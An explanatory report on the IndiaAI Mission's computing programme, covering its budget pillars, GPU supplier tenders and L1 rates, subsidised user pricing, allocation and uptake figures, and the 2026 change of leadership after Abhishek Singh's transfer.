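# The IndiaAI Mission's computing programme: GPU tenders, subsidised access and Abhishek Singh's tenure

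## The mission, its money and the people who run it

The IndiaAI Mission is the Government of India's five-year programme to support the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the country. The Union Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore, about US$1.25 billion at the time. (A crore is 10 million, and a lakh, also used in Indian official figures, is 100,000.) The largest share of the money pays part of what Indian researchers, start-ups and public bodies are charged to use privately owned graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models.

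The Cabinet set a target of 10,000 or more GPUs and promised that the mission would "ensure the tech sovereignty of India" in a statement published in full on PMIndia, the Prime Minister's website. The statement listed seven areas of work, which officials call pillars, but did not divide the money among them. The government first disclosed that division nine months later, when Jitin Prasada, the minister of state (a junior minister) for electronics and information technology, answered a question in the lower house of Parliament, as Agrawal reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (2024). The sums below come from Prasada's reply to the upper house on 20 December 2024, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published as *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

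| Pillar | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to GPUs, and a marketplace for AI services and ready-trained models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Development of Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups from first idea to commercial product | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University courses, fellowships and training labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
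| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | A single point of access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 10,371.92 | 100% |

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Compute and foundation models together take 63% of the outlay. The safety pillar is by far the smallest, with a budget one-fifth the size of the allowance for overheads. The outlay is planned for the full five years, but the government sets the mission's budget each year. Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, has pointed out that recent yearly budgets look low beside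 the five-year total.

### Why GPUs came first

Training a foundation model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, as it processes text, images or speech. A GPU performs thousands of the necessary calculations at once, and training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of linked GPUs running for weeks. A team without such a cluster can adapt other people's models but cannot train a large one of its own.

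The Indian state had few of these chips to share. In February 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, gave Parliament his ministry's inventory, *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). AIRAWAT, which the ministry had set up for research labs, industry and start-ups, had 320 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. PARAM Siddhi-AI, a second public machine, had 336. Joined together, the two ranked 75th on the 2023 Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Another 1,132 GPUs were being commissioned under the National Supercomputing Mission, which began in 2015. The Cabinet's target of 10,000 was about fifteen times the 656 GPUs in the two machines that Vaishnaw described as working.

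Developers could also rent chips commercially, but the costs add up quickly. Rental is usually priced by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. S. Krishnan, Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and its most senior civil servant, put the international price at $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. At that price, running 1,000 GPUs for thirty days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, costs between $1.8 million and $2.2 million. A developer usually needs several such runs, since early attempts fail or serve only as tests.

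### Subsidising use and leaving construction to companies

The Cabinet's statement described infrastructure "built through public-private partnership", which left open who would pay for the chips and the buildings around them. MeitY resolved this by subsidising GPU users. In August 2024 the mission invited companies to apply for empanelment, which is admission to a list of approved suppliers. A GPU counts as onboarded once an approved supplier offers it to the programme, even if no one has installed it or switched it on. It counts as allocated once the mission assigns it to an approved user, who then pays a reduced rate per GPU-hour. The figure of around 38,000 GPUs that officials were using in early 2026 is a count of onboarded chips.

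Krishnan explained the choice at the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the government wanted private companies to invest in data centres and AI computing, and "instead of directly subsidizing data centers" it had chosen to subsidise access. Affordable prices would attract researchers, students and small firms, and the prospect of these customers would attract investors. Abhishek Singh, the mission's chief executive until March 2026, gave a more budgetary reason in *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, an interview with Swissnex, Switzerland's science and innovation network. He said computing infrastructure is very expensive, so the government preferred to let the private sector buy it and to give the incentive to end users. The Takshashila Institution interprets the subsidy similarly, as a way to create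 demand for domestic data centres while making the government's priority uses cheaper.

The arrangement moves risk from the state to the suppliers. A company that buys GPUs bears the loss if they stand idle or if newer chips make them outdated, while the government's spending on subsidies depends on use. However, the state owns none of the subsidised chips when the programme ends, and it depends on companies being willing to offer the types that users want. Krishnan said the government had "underwritten the market", which overstates the terms of empanelment, because the government does not buy anything by admitting a company to the list.

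Krishnan said users in India paid around $0.65 per GPU-hour, which he described as both a third and a quarter of the global cost. By his own figures, it was between 22% and 26%, so "a quarter" is more accurate. At that price, the thirty-day run on 1,000 GPUs would cost the user about $470,000. He also said builders had help from outside the mission, because the latest national budget had clarified how India taxes foreign companies that set up cloud and AI infrastructure there to serve customers abroad.

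One exception to the reliance on private chips is a government order for an AI computing system of about 1.1 exaflops, which the news agency ANI reported in August 2026 in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The system will stand in a data centre at Shastri Park, Delhi, which belongs to the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the central government's technology agency. An exaflop is one billion billion (10¹⁸) arithmetical operations per second. AIRAWAT's 320 GPUs are rated at 200 "AI petaflops", or 0.2 exaflops, so on the same basis the new system would have five and a half times AIRAWAT's capacity, equal to about 1,760 A100s. This comparison is rough because chips run several times faster with less precise numbers, and ANI's report does not give the precision behind the 1.1 exaflops. It also does not give the cost. Even on a generous reading, the order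 is small compared with the pool of private GPUs.

### Who decides what

The Cabinet fixed the mission's purpose and total budget. Vaishnaw is the minister responsible, and he and Prasada answer for the programme in Parliament. Below them, MeitY, with Krishnan as its Secretary, sets policy. The IndiaAI Independent Business Division does the daily work and published the August 2024 invitation to suppliers. It is part of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the ministry.

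The mission's chief executive leads that work but does not run the Digital India Corporation, which houses the mission. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on 'Democratizing AI'* describes a press conference before the summit at which Singh appeared as chief executive of IndiaAI beside Akhil Kumar, the corporation's managing director and chief executive. The IndiaAI post has gone to members of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the senior career civil service. The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet decides where such officers serve and for how long, so the chief executive's term does not depend on the mission.

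### Abhishek Singh as chief executive

Singh joined the IAS in 1995 and belongs to its Nagaland cadre, the group of officers assigned to that north-eastern state. He holds two engineering degrees from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and a master's degree in public administration from Harvard, according to Elets eGov, a magazine on digital government. He ran information technology, engineering and storage at the Food Corporation of India, the central government's grain agency, and then held senior posts in Nagaland's government from 2017 to 2019, including principal secretary to the chief minister.

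His most recent period at MeitY began on 2 October 2019, according to his farewell post, which Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle* recounts. He led MyGov (the government's platform for public participation), the National e-Governance Division and, for a time, the Digital India Corporation. It is less clear exactly when he became chief executive of the mission, but NIC's journal Informatics records that he already held the post on 21 April 2025, when he also became Director General of NIC. From then on he was simultaneously Additional Secretary in MeitY, head of NIC and chief executive of IndiaAI. Elets eGov describes the mission as an "additional charge", the civil service's term for a post that an officer holds on top of a main one.

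Singh's public account of the GPU shortage changed as the programme grew. During the mission's first round of tenders, he said in Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Set to Simplify the Common Man’s Life Just Like UPI* that nearly 18,000 GPUs from ten providers were "significantly solving the challenge". Around the time of the February 2026 summit, in Outlook Business' *India Has Become the World’s Third Biggest AI Ecosystem*, he put the total at about 38,000 and still expected to add at least 20,000 more. In that interview, he said MeitY's role was to supply shared layers (GPUs, data and models) on which other departments would build their own applications. When asked about defence and space, he left both to the departments concerned.

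Singh treated talent as India's main advantage. He cited Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* to Swissnex, which places India second to the United States in "relative AI skill penetration". That ranking draws on the skills people list on LinkedIn, so it is stronger evidence of a broad workforce than of many people who can train a large model from scratch. Singh conceded that India was "a bit behind the US and China". He also acknowledged that Nvidia controls much of the market for AI chips, but added that Nvidia depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer and a Dutch toolmaker.

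The shortage of data in Indian languages worried Singh more. He said Wikipedia, a common source of training text, had more than 7 million articles in English but only 150,000 to 200,000 in Hindi and a few thousand in some other Indian languages. A developer with plenty of GPUs but little Konkani text will still produce a model that handles Konkani badly. As remedies, Singh pointed to Bhashini, the government's language-technology project, which asks native speakers to contribute samples of their languages, and AI Kosh, the mission's data platform, which held over 7,000 datasets by early 2026. He repeatedly described spoken services as the purpose of this work. Deccan Herald quotes him telling *Time* magazine that a farmer should be able to call a toll-free number and ask what to do for a crop.

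### The change of leadership in 2026

In October 2024 the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet (2024) extended Singh's time at MeitY to 20 June 2026 "or until further orders, whichever is earlier". On 31 March 2026 the committee moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs India's main university entrance examinations, as its Director General. The new post carried the rank and pay of a Secretary, a step above his previous one. The committee named no successor at the mission. Business Today reported the move as part of a wider reshuffle that also gave the information and broadcasting ministry a new secretary. Press reports noted that the February summit had drawn criticism over logistics and security, but Tech Observer found that no official document had linked the transfer to the summit.

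The mission then had no chief executive for about two months. Priyank Bharti became the new head of NIC on 21 May, according to Informatics' *Shri Priyank Bharti, IAS Assumes Charge as Director General, NIC* (2026). On 2 June, Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported that Saurabh Vijay, who heads the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), had been appointed to run the mission as well. UIDAI manages Aadhaar, the identity system that covers more than a billion residents. Vijay is an IAS officer of the 1998 intake who trained as a civil engineer at IIT Delhi and had managed expenditure in Maharashtra's finance department.

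On 5 June the mission announced that Vijay had taken charge and that Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, had become chief operating officer (Webindia123, *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Shrivastava replaced Kavita Bhatia, whom Elets eGov had expected to stay on for continuity. The reshuffle separated the mission from NIC but did not give it a full-time head, since Vijay, like Singh, holds the post as an additional charge. Krishnan provided some continuity above Vijay. He was still Secretary of MeitY in mid-June, when he launched a video model that the mission had supported (The Pioneer, *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models*, 2026).

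## How the tenders bring in GPUs

Companies join the programme by answering a tender known as a request for empanelment. IndiaAI, the division that runs the mission, published the first on 16 August 2024, inviting data-centre owners and cloud companies to offer AI chips, storage and networking to users it would approve. Each bidder had to make at least 1,000 "AI compute units" available within six months of signing, according to the tender document, as quoted by the news agency PTI in Rediff's *India AI Mission Invites Bids for AI Infrastructure Providers* (2024).

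### One tender from start to finish

More than 50 service providers came to a meeting in late August 2024 to question officials about the terms. Bids were originally due on 6 September, but after the meeting IndiaAI corrected the tender document and moved the deadline to 28 November. Each bidder submitted its technical and financial proposals separately, as set out in IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024). This let officials judge whether a company could do the work before seeing its prices.

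Officials opened the technical proposals of 19 bidders on 2 December. They invited 13 to present and found ten qualified: CMS Computers, CtrlS Datacenters, E2E Networks, Jio Platforms, Locuz, NxtGen, Orient Technologies, Tata Communications, Vensysco and Yotta. They opened the ten companies' price bids on 22 January 2025, more than five months after the tender began. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) contains the results.

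Bidders quoted an hourly price for each type of chip they offered, with separate prices for on-demand use and for reservations of one, six and twelve months. The lowest bid for a type is its L1 rate. IndiaAI first admits the company that made that bid, then admits other companies offering the same chip only if they agree to match the price. No single company therefore wins the tender, and a company can supply one type of chip but not another. Admission lasts 36 months, and the two sides can agree to extend it by 12.

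The table gives on-demand L1 rates for single chips in rupees per hour, before any subsidy. The May column shows rates from the second round of bidding, as reported in MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

| Chip | Market price, January 2025 | L1 rate, January 2025 | Discount | L1 rate, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 480.00 | 170.00 (E2E) | 65% | 153.00 (Cyfuture) |
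| Nvidia H200 SXM | 645.00 | 140.00 (NxtGen) | 78% | 140.00 (Netmagic) |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 226.00 | 151.00 (E2E) | 33% | 135.90 (Cyfuture) |
| Nvidia B200 SXM | not offered | not offered | | 323.00 (Yotta) |
| AMD MI300X | 378.00 | 210.28 (Jio) | 44% | 168.22 (Cyfuture) |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 110.00 | 64.00 (NxtGen) | 42% | 57.60 (Cyfuture) |
| Amazon Trainium | 153.19 | 136.19 (Locuz) | 11% | 130.21 (Vensysco) |

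Different companies set the lowest price for different chips, so a more powerful chip sometimes has a lower rate. The H200, a newer version of the H100 with more memory, was cheaper than the H100.

### How large the discounts are

In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's (MeitY's) reply to Parliament in February 2025, Vaishnaw said that the average discount across all chips in the first round was 42% and the average rate was ₹115.85 an hour. These discounts are measured against published market prices, which were high in India. PTI had reported in August 2024 that renting GPUs there cost an estimated twice as much as in countries with many GPUs installed. MeitY's market price for an H100, ₹480 or about $5.50 at the time, fits that estimate. It is roughly double the international price of $2.50 to $3 that Krishnan gave a year later. Measured against Krishnan's range, E2E's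 winning bid was a discount of between a fifth and a third, rather than 65%.

Some of the published discounts are also inflated. For a block of eight H100 SXM chips, MeitY reported a discount of 88%, from ₹11,208 to ₹1,360. Eight chips at MeitY's own market price for a single chip would cost ₹3,840, which makes the discount 65%. ₹11,208 is also the market price listed for eight of the PCIe version of the H100, so MeitY may have compared two different products.

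### Who pays when a chip stands idle

IndiaAI and the users pay only for the hours used, so a supplier with its own data centre recovers the cost of its chips hour by hour. At ₹153 an hour, an H100 that runs without a break brings in about ₹13.4 lakh a year. Suppliers accept lower rates for longer reservations to avoid the risk of idle chips. E2E's H100 rate in the first round fell from ₹170 on demand to ₹130 for a twelve-month reservation, a cut of 24%.

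Some suppliers avoid most of this risk because they do not buy the chips. Vensysco and Locuz work with Amazon Web Services, Ishan Infotech with Oracle, and Netmagic with Google Cloud, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. They can offer capacity in a global provider's data centres, but they have less control over its cost. That may explain why Locuz, the lowest bidder for Amazon's chips in the first round, bid only 11% below the market price. Cyfuture buys its own chips, and had ordered the 1,184 it was offering before officials opened its price bid.

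### Three rounds of bidding

In March 2025, Prasada told Parliament that the mission would invite new suppliers every quarter to keep up with changes in technology and prices. Their bids could not exceed the existing L1 rates, he said in MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), so the lowest price in one round became the ceiling for the next. The second request went out on 21 February and closed on 30 April.

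| Round | Results | Approved suppliers | GPUs added | Official total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2025 | 10 | 18,417 | 18,417 |
| Second | May 2025 | 14 | 15,916 | 34,333 |
| Third | Mid-2025 | 14 | about 3,850 | about 38,183 |

Bidders offered 18,693 chips in the first round, of which 12,896 (69%) were Nvidia H100s and 1,480 were Nvidia H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). They also offered AMD's MI300X and MI325X, Intel's Gaudi 2, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia2.

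Seven companies qualified in the second round. Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta were already suppliers. Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech and Sify had bid in the first round without qualifying, and Netmagic was new. Vensysco proposed 2,300 chips, 2,000 of them H100s, and Yotta offered Nvidia's newer B200. Cyfuture set many of the new L1 rates, including those for the H100 SXM, the A100 and the Gaudi 2, by bidding exactly 10% below the old ones. The rate for a block of eight H100 PCIe chips fell the most in rupees, by ₹7,958 an hour to ₹2,008. One published rate rose despite the ceiling, with a single H100 NVL, another version of the chip, going from ₹140 to ₹168.74 on demand. This may be because MeitY's table shows the lowest bid of that round rather than the rate in force.

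The third round added chips from existing suppliers but no new companies. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India summarised an Economic Times report on the round in *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. Sify offered 2,500 units: 1,000 of Google's Trillium AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), 800 of Nvidia's H200s and 700 of its smaller L4s. Locuz added 1,300 H100s and Ishan Infotech another 50 TPUs. Vensysco lowered its prices without adding hardware. IndiaAI then asked suppliers from the earlier rounds to match the new lowest (L1) rates.

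The official total counts all these units equally, although they differ greatly in power. In May 2025 an hour on a B200 cost about seven times as much as an hour on an L4. The total of 38,000 is therefore a poor measure of how many large models Indian developers could train at once.

### Why the first round has three totals

Official statements give three figures for the first round. Vaishnaw said in February 2025 that qualified bidders had submitted 18,693 GPUs. In March, Prasada said approved suppliers had offered 14,517 at L1 rates. By the end of May, MeitY counted 18,417 as approved and used this figure in the running total.

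MeitY did not explain the changes, but they may result from the tender procedure. The first figure counts the chips in bids, before companies had decided whether to accept the L1 rates. The second counts the chips available at L1 rates two months after officials opened the price bids, when 4,176 of those offered were not yet available at those rates. More suppliers may have agreed to match the rates between March and May, which would explain why the third figure is only 276 below the original offer. If so, the requirement to match the lowest price delayed about a fifth of the supply but excluded very little of it.

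The three rounds add up to 38,183 GPUs, 48 fewer than the 38,231 reported to Parliament in March 2026 (*IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem*, 2026). The source of this smaller gap is unclear.

### Onboarded and installed

An onboarded GPU may not have been delivered yet. In February 2025, Vaishnaw said 14,461 of the 18,693 chips offered were installed and ready for use, so much of the first round consisted of machines the companies already had. According to Swarajya, he said on 30 May that more than 18,000 first-round GPUs "have already been deployed and are being used".

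At a review meeting on 16 June, Singh and the suppliers found that just over 17,300 GPUs had been installed, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. That was about half of the 34,333 GPUs officially onboarded at the time. Jio Platforms and CtrlS had not yet deployed any, and replied that they had until 7 August, six months after they received their letters of intent.

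Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology later listed high hardware costs and global supply chain delays among the problems facing India's plans for large GPU clusters, and advised MeitY to consult outside experts, according to *Parliamentary panel recommends MeitY should seek expert views on GPU plans*.

MeitY gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology a different reason for the mission's slow start. In the committee's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the ministry explained the mid-year cut to the mission's 2025–26 budget by saying that the early work had gone into setting up the institution, consulting interested parties and writing guidelines. It added that activity had sped up in recent months. This explains the low spending in the first year or so, but it doesn't explain the late deliveries. MeitY also told the committee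 that it planned 3,000 "sovereign" GPUs in addition to those from private suppliers.

### The promised additions

A fourth round was under way around the end of 2025. Singh said at least five new providers had shown interest, and he expected about 8,000 B200s in January.

Vaishnaw then announced a much larger increase at the AI Impact Summit on 17 February 2026, saying India would add 20,000 GPUs to its existing 38,000 "in the coming weeks", according to *India's AI Moment* (2026) from the government's Press Information Bureau. Republic World (2026) reported the wait as one week. Ten days after the announcement, Vaishnaw set a goal of at least 200,000 GPUs, according to Angel One's *India Targets 200,000-GPU Infrastructure to Accelerate AI Mission*.

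The official total was 38,231 on 25 March and still did not include the 20,000 GPUs. One undated report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, put the total at 62,000, but later accounts do not support that figure. In July, Vaishnaw was still assuring industry leaders that capacity would grow, but he gave no number or date, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). In August, Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) still gave the total as more than 38,000.

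In October, eight months after Vaishnaw had promised 20,000 GPUs within weeks, an official told Business Standard that the latest round would bring in 10,000 new GPUs. The newspaper gave average prices for the first three rounds but no results for a fourth, so the 10,000 probably belong to the fourth round or a replacement for it. They may also be part of Vaishnaw's 20,000, since private GPUs enter the official total through bidding. The government has not said how the two numbers relate, so adding them could count the same chips twice.

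The number of suppliers is also uncertain. ANI reported 15 in August (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*), while Business Standard reported 14 in October.

### The new terms of October 2026

The October round also shifts the cost of idle GPUs from suppliers to the government. An unnamed official told Business Standard that MeitY has changed the terms so that the government will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. The official said this would give suppliers a proper valuation for their GPUs and help them attract investors. A supplier can show lenders a government contract as evidence of income, which a place on the approved list does not guarantee.

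The purchase could cost more than the ₹4,563 crore allotted to the whole compute pillar for the mission's five years. Running 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years, or 43,800 hours, would supply 438 million GPU-hours. These would cost roughly ₹5,000 crore at the average L1 rate of about ₹115 per GPU-hour, or about ₹2,500 crore if all the GPUs were Gaudi 2s, which are cheaper. Users' payments would recover part of the cost, and the government may intend to buy only some of the hours. The official did not give a budget or say what share of the hours the government would buy.

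Under the new terms, the government would pay for the hours it had bought even if nobody applied to use them. It would also bear the risk of falling prices. The L1 rate for an H100 fell 10% between January and May 2025, and Sahdev argues that a chip is outdated within a few years. If the government fixed a price in late 2026, it could still be paying that price in 2031, more than two years after the mission's planned end.

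Suppliers would also be able to sell capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. Officials said the government had accepted this request from the industry because there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Foreign sales would keep the companies profitable until Indian demand grew. One official said the rates abroad would have to be higher because the government subsidises the L1 price. But the subsidy lowers the user's bill without reducing the supplier's income, so a supplier would earn more from a customer paying above the L1 rate than from one sent by the mission.

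That could leave Indian users at a disadvantage when chips are scarce, unless the government reserves capacity for them. The five-year purchase would reserve the hours it covers, but the officials did not describe similar protection for GPUs from earlier rounds. Two weeks after the officials spoke of weak demand, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that the country's AI builders were struggling to get the chips, memory and power they needed.

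## How users get GPUs, what they pay and what has been used

Users apply for GPUs on the IndiaAI Compute Portal, which opened in March 2025 and lists the approved suppliers, their services and their rates. It is open to researchers, students, start-ups, small and medium-sized firms and government bodies.

### Applying through the portal

Applicants log in with a government digital identity, such as an account with DigiLocker, the state's online store for personal documents. They then fill in a registration form and upload proof of eligibility. Established researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent AI journal. A start-up needs experience in AI and recognition from the commerce ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which recognises firms up to ten years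 old with a yearly turnover of no more than ₹100 crore. Some applicants also need a letter from a senior official or the head of their organisation.

Once officials have verified these documents, the applicant submits a project proposal. It explains the technical approach and expected impact, and includes a draft bill based on the portal's rate list. Applicants who want a subsidy request it at the same time.

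Small requests that don't involve a subsidy can take a fast route, according to a survey of India's AI infrastructure by the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. The route covers requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs. Established researchers and holders of IndiaAI fellowships get their GPUs automatically if enough are available. Students and early-stage researchers need an endorsement from their institution, and start-ups need clearance from a centre attached to MeitY's Startup Hub. An allocation of 5,000 GPU-hours would run 50 GPUs for about four days, or eight GPUs for 26 days. That would suit a team adapting an existing model, but not one training a large model from scratch.

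The Programme Monitoring and Evaluation Committee reviews all larger requests and any request for a subsidy. It considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience. It then decides how much computing to grant and what share of the cost the mission will pay.

According to IndiaAI, applicants submit requests to the committee between the 1st and the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes its list of approved users around the 10th of the next month. Missing the 25th by a day therefore lengthens the wait from about two weeks to about six. Successful applicants must start using their GPUs within 30 days or the approval expires. They pay their share of the cost directly to the supplier each billing cycle.

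### What users pay

The price depends on the L1 rate, the lowest bid for the type of chip:

**User's price = L1 rate × (1 − subsidy share)**

The subsidy normally covers up to 40% of the cost, but it can cover the full cost for companies building foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI*.

A start-up that wants 16 GPUs for 30 days needs 11,520 GPU-hours (16 × 24 × 30), so its request goes to the committee. At ₹115.85 an hour, the average L1 rate in the first round of bidding, the bill is about ₹13.3 lakh. With a 40% subsidy, the start-up pays about ₹8.0 lakh and the mission pays ₹5.3 lakh. If the chips are H100s at the May 2025 rate of ₹153 an hour, the bill is ₹17.6 lakh and the start-up pays ₹10.6 lakh after the same subsidy.

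Officials usually advertise a single price of ₹65 an hour, but this is an average, and the chips most useful for training cost more. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government briefing issued just before the February summit, lists more than 38,000 "high-end GPUs" at ₹65 an hour and describes the price as nearly a third of the global average. In July 2025, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the average subsidised rate was about ₹65 and an H100 cost ₹92, the news agency IANS reported. The ₹92 is 60% of the H100's L1 rate, so it assumes the full 40% subsidy, and users with a smaller subsidy pay more.

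Taking 40% off ₹115.85 gives about ₹69.5, not ₹65. The second round of bidding may explain the difference, because it cut many L1 rates by 10%. A subsidised average of ₹65 implies an average L1 rate of about ₹108. However, Business Standard put the average L1 rate at nearly ₹115 after three rounds, which would make the subsidised average ₹69.

The ₹115.85 figure is an average. Vaishnaw described it that way in a reply to Parliament in February 2025, and a month later Prasada put the "average L1 rate" at ₹115 in another reply, according to MeitY. The bids support this reading, since the L1 rate for Intel's Gaudi 2 in that round was only ₹64. The Centre for Society and Policy instead describes ₹115.85 as the rate for lower-tier GPUs and puts high-end ones at about ₹150.

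The advertised average price probably counts each type of chip once, regardless of how many suppliers offered. H100s made up 69% of the chips in the first round. At the on-demand rate of ₹170 for the SXM version, they alone would have contributed ₹117 to an average weighted by the number of chips. The typical GPU in the programme therefore probably costs more than the advertised average.

How much a user saves depends on where else they would have rented. The table compares prices for Nvidia's A100, an older chip that many clouds offer. The programme's rates come from the May 2025 bids, and the others come from the Centre for Society and Policy. Dollar prices are converted at ₹87 to the dollar.

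| Where a user rents an A100 | ₹ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| IndiaAI, with a 40% subsidy | 82 |
| IndiaAI, without a subsidy | 136 |
| AIRAWAT, the public supercomputer, without a subsidy | about 160 |
| E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company (version with less memory) | about 180 |
| Large international clouds | 320–357 |

The subsidised price is about a quarter of what the international clouds charge and half of AIRAWAT's price. For the H100, the closest comparison is the international range of $2.50 to $3 (about ₹218 to ₹261 at the same exchange rate) that Krishnan gave in February 2026, though he did not say which chip he meant. If he meant the H100, a user paying ₹92 was paying 35% to 42% of the international price. By October 2026, the H100's L1 rate was around ₹140, according to Business Standard, which would lower the subsidised price to ₹84.

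### How much of the capacity is in use

By November 2025, the mission had allocated 22,754 GPUs, about 60% of those onboarded. The Centre for Society and Policy took this figure from the portal. The portal then had 194 registered users, including 62 established researchers and academic institutions, 55 start-ups and small firms, and 42 government bodies.

Allocated GPUs are not necessarily in use. In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* put the number in use at 15,114, or about 40% of the total, and counted just over 300 users. According to a letter from IndiaAI to suppliers, which the Economic Times reported and the website veda.ng relayed, users were running 7,418 GPUs, or 22% of the 33,099 that suppliers had committed. The mission had assigned 12,638. The letter is weaker evidence because MeitY has not published it and veda.ng gives no date for it.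 Its figure for assigned GPUs is also far below the 22,754 on the portal, perhaps because some projects had ended or the two counts use different definitions.

The number of approved projects has kept rising, from 190 in March 2026 to 237 in August. Prasada told Parliament that month that the mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for these projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Running 38,000 GPUs continuously for a year would provide about 333 million GPU-hours, so the sanctioned hours equal about 2.8% of one year's capacity.

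That percentage is misleading because the 93.18 lakh hours almost certainly exclude the foundation-model projects. Prasada listed the 20 selected model proposals separately. One of those companies, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 179 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects.

At an average L1 rate of ₹115, 93.18 lakh hours would cost about ₹107 crore before any subsidy. The portal's running total of subsidies had reached ₹1,325.87 crore by May 2026, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, so most of that money must be for other hours. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* reports that more than 85% of the subsidy has gone to companies and institutes building Indian models.

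These sums allow a rough estimate of the hours granted to model builders. If the mission paid the full L1 rate of ₹153 for H100s, 85% of ₹1,325.87 crore would buy about 74 million GPU-hours, or 22% of a year's capacity. If the grants covered only part of the price, the same money would buy more hours. Developers may spread the hours over more than a year and may not use them all.

Business Standard reported that officials were still worried about low uptake in India in October 2026. The Takshashila Institution blames the approval process, arguing that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one because the government must check applicants to prevent waste. It suggests instead giving developers vouchers that they can spend immediately on any cloud that meets common technical standards. In return, developers would have to publish the resulting models and datasets.

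Users and cloud specialists made more specific complaints to the journalist Akshita Singh for *India's AI compute race* (2026). Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, said a seven-day cap on leases makes it risky to adapt existing models, and that companies with fixed-price contracts cannot easily absorb a sudden rise in computing costs. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past failures at AIRAWAT and said researchers need guarantees of reliable service. He also said a large share of the GPUs are better suited to running finished models than to training the largest ones. More than two-thirds of the chips in the first round were H100s, which is hard to reconcile with his claim, but later rounds added many smaller chips.

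The programme may also be a poor match for what start-ups want. Kate estimated that training uses about 80% of the GPU-hours, while more than 60% of the start-ups requesting access want GPUs for inference (running a finished model for customers). A company offering a chatbot needs a few GPUs every day for as long as the service lasts, but a committee that meets monthly and judges projects on their national importance is better suited to awarding research grants.

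Akshita Singh's interviewees disagreed about who should have priority. Subbarao warned that first-come, first-served allocation would favour institutions that are good at writing proposals. He wanted researchers in Indian languages and AI safety to get a basic allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, wanted to concentrate GPUs on a few developers because advanced models benefit so much from scale. In practice, a few model builders receive most of the subsidy, which is closer to Balaji's approach.

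### Budgets and actual spending

India's financial year runs from April to March. The government sets a budget estimate before the year begins and issues a revised estimate before it ends. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published these figures for the whole mission, in ₹ crore.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY's request | 551.75 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 |
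| Budget estimate | 551.75 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 |
| Revised estimate | 173.00 | 800.00 | not yet set |
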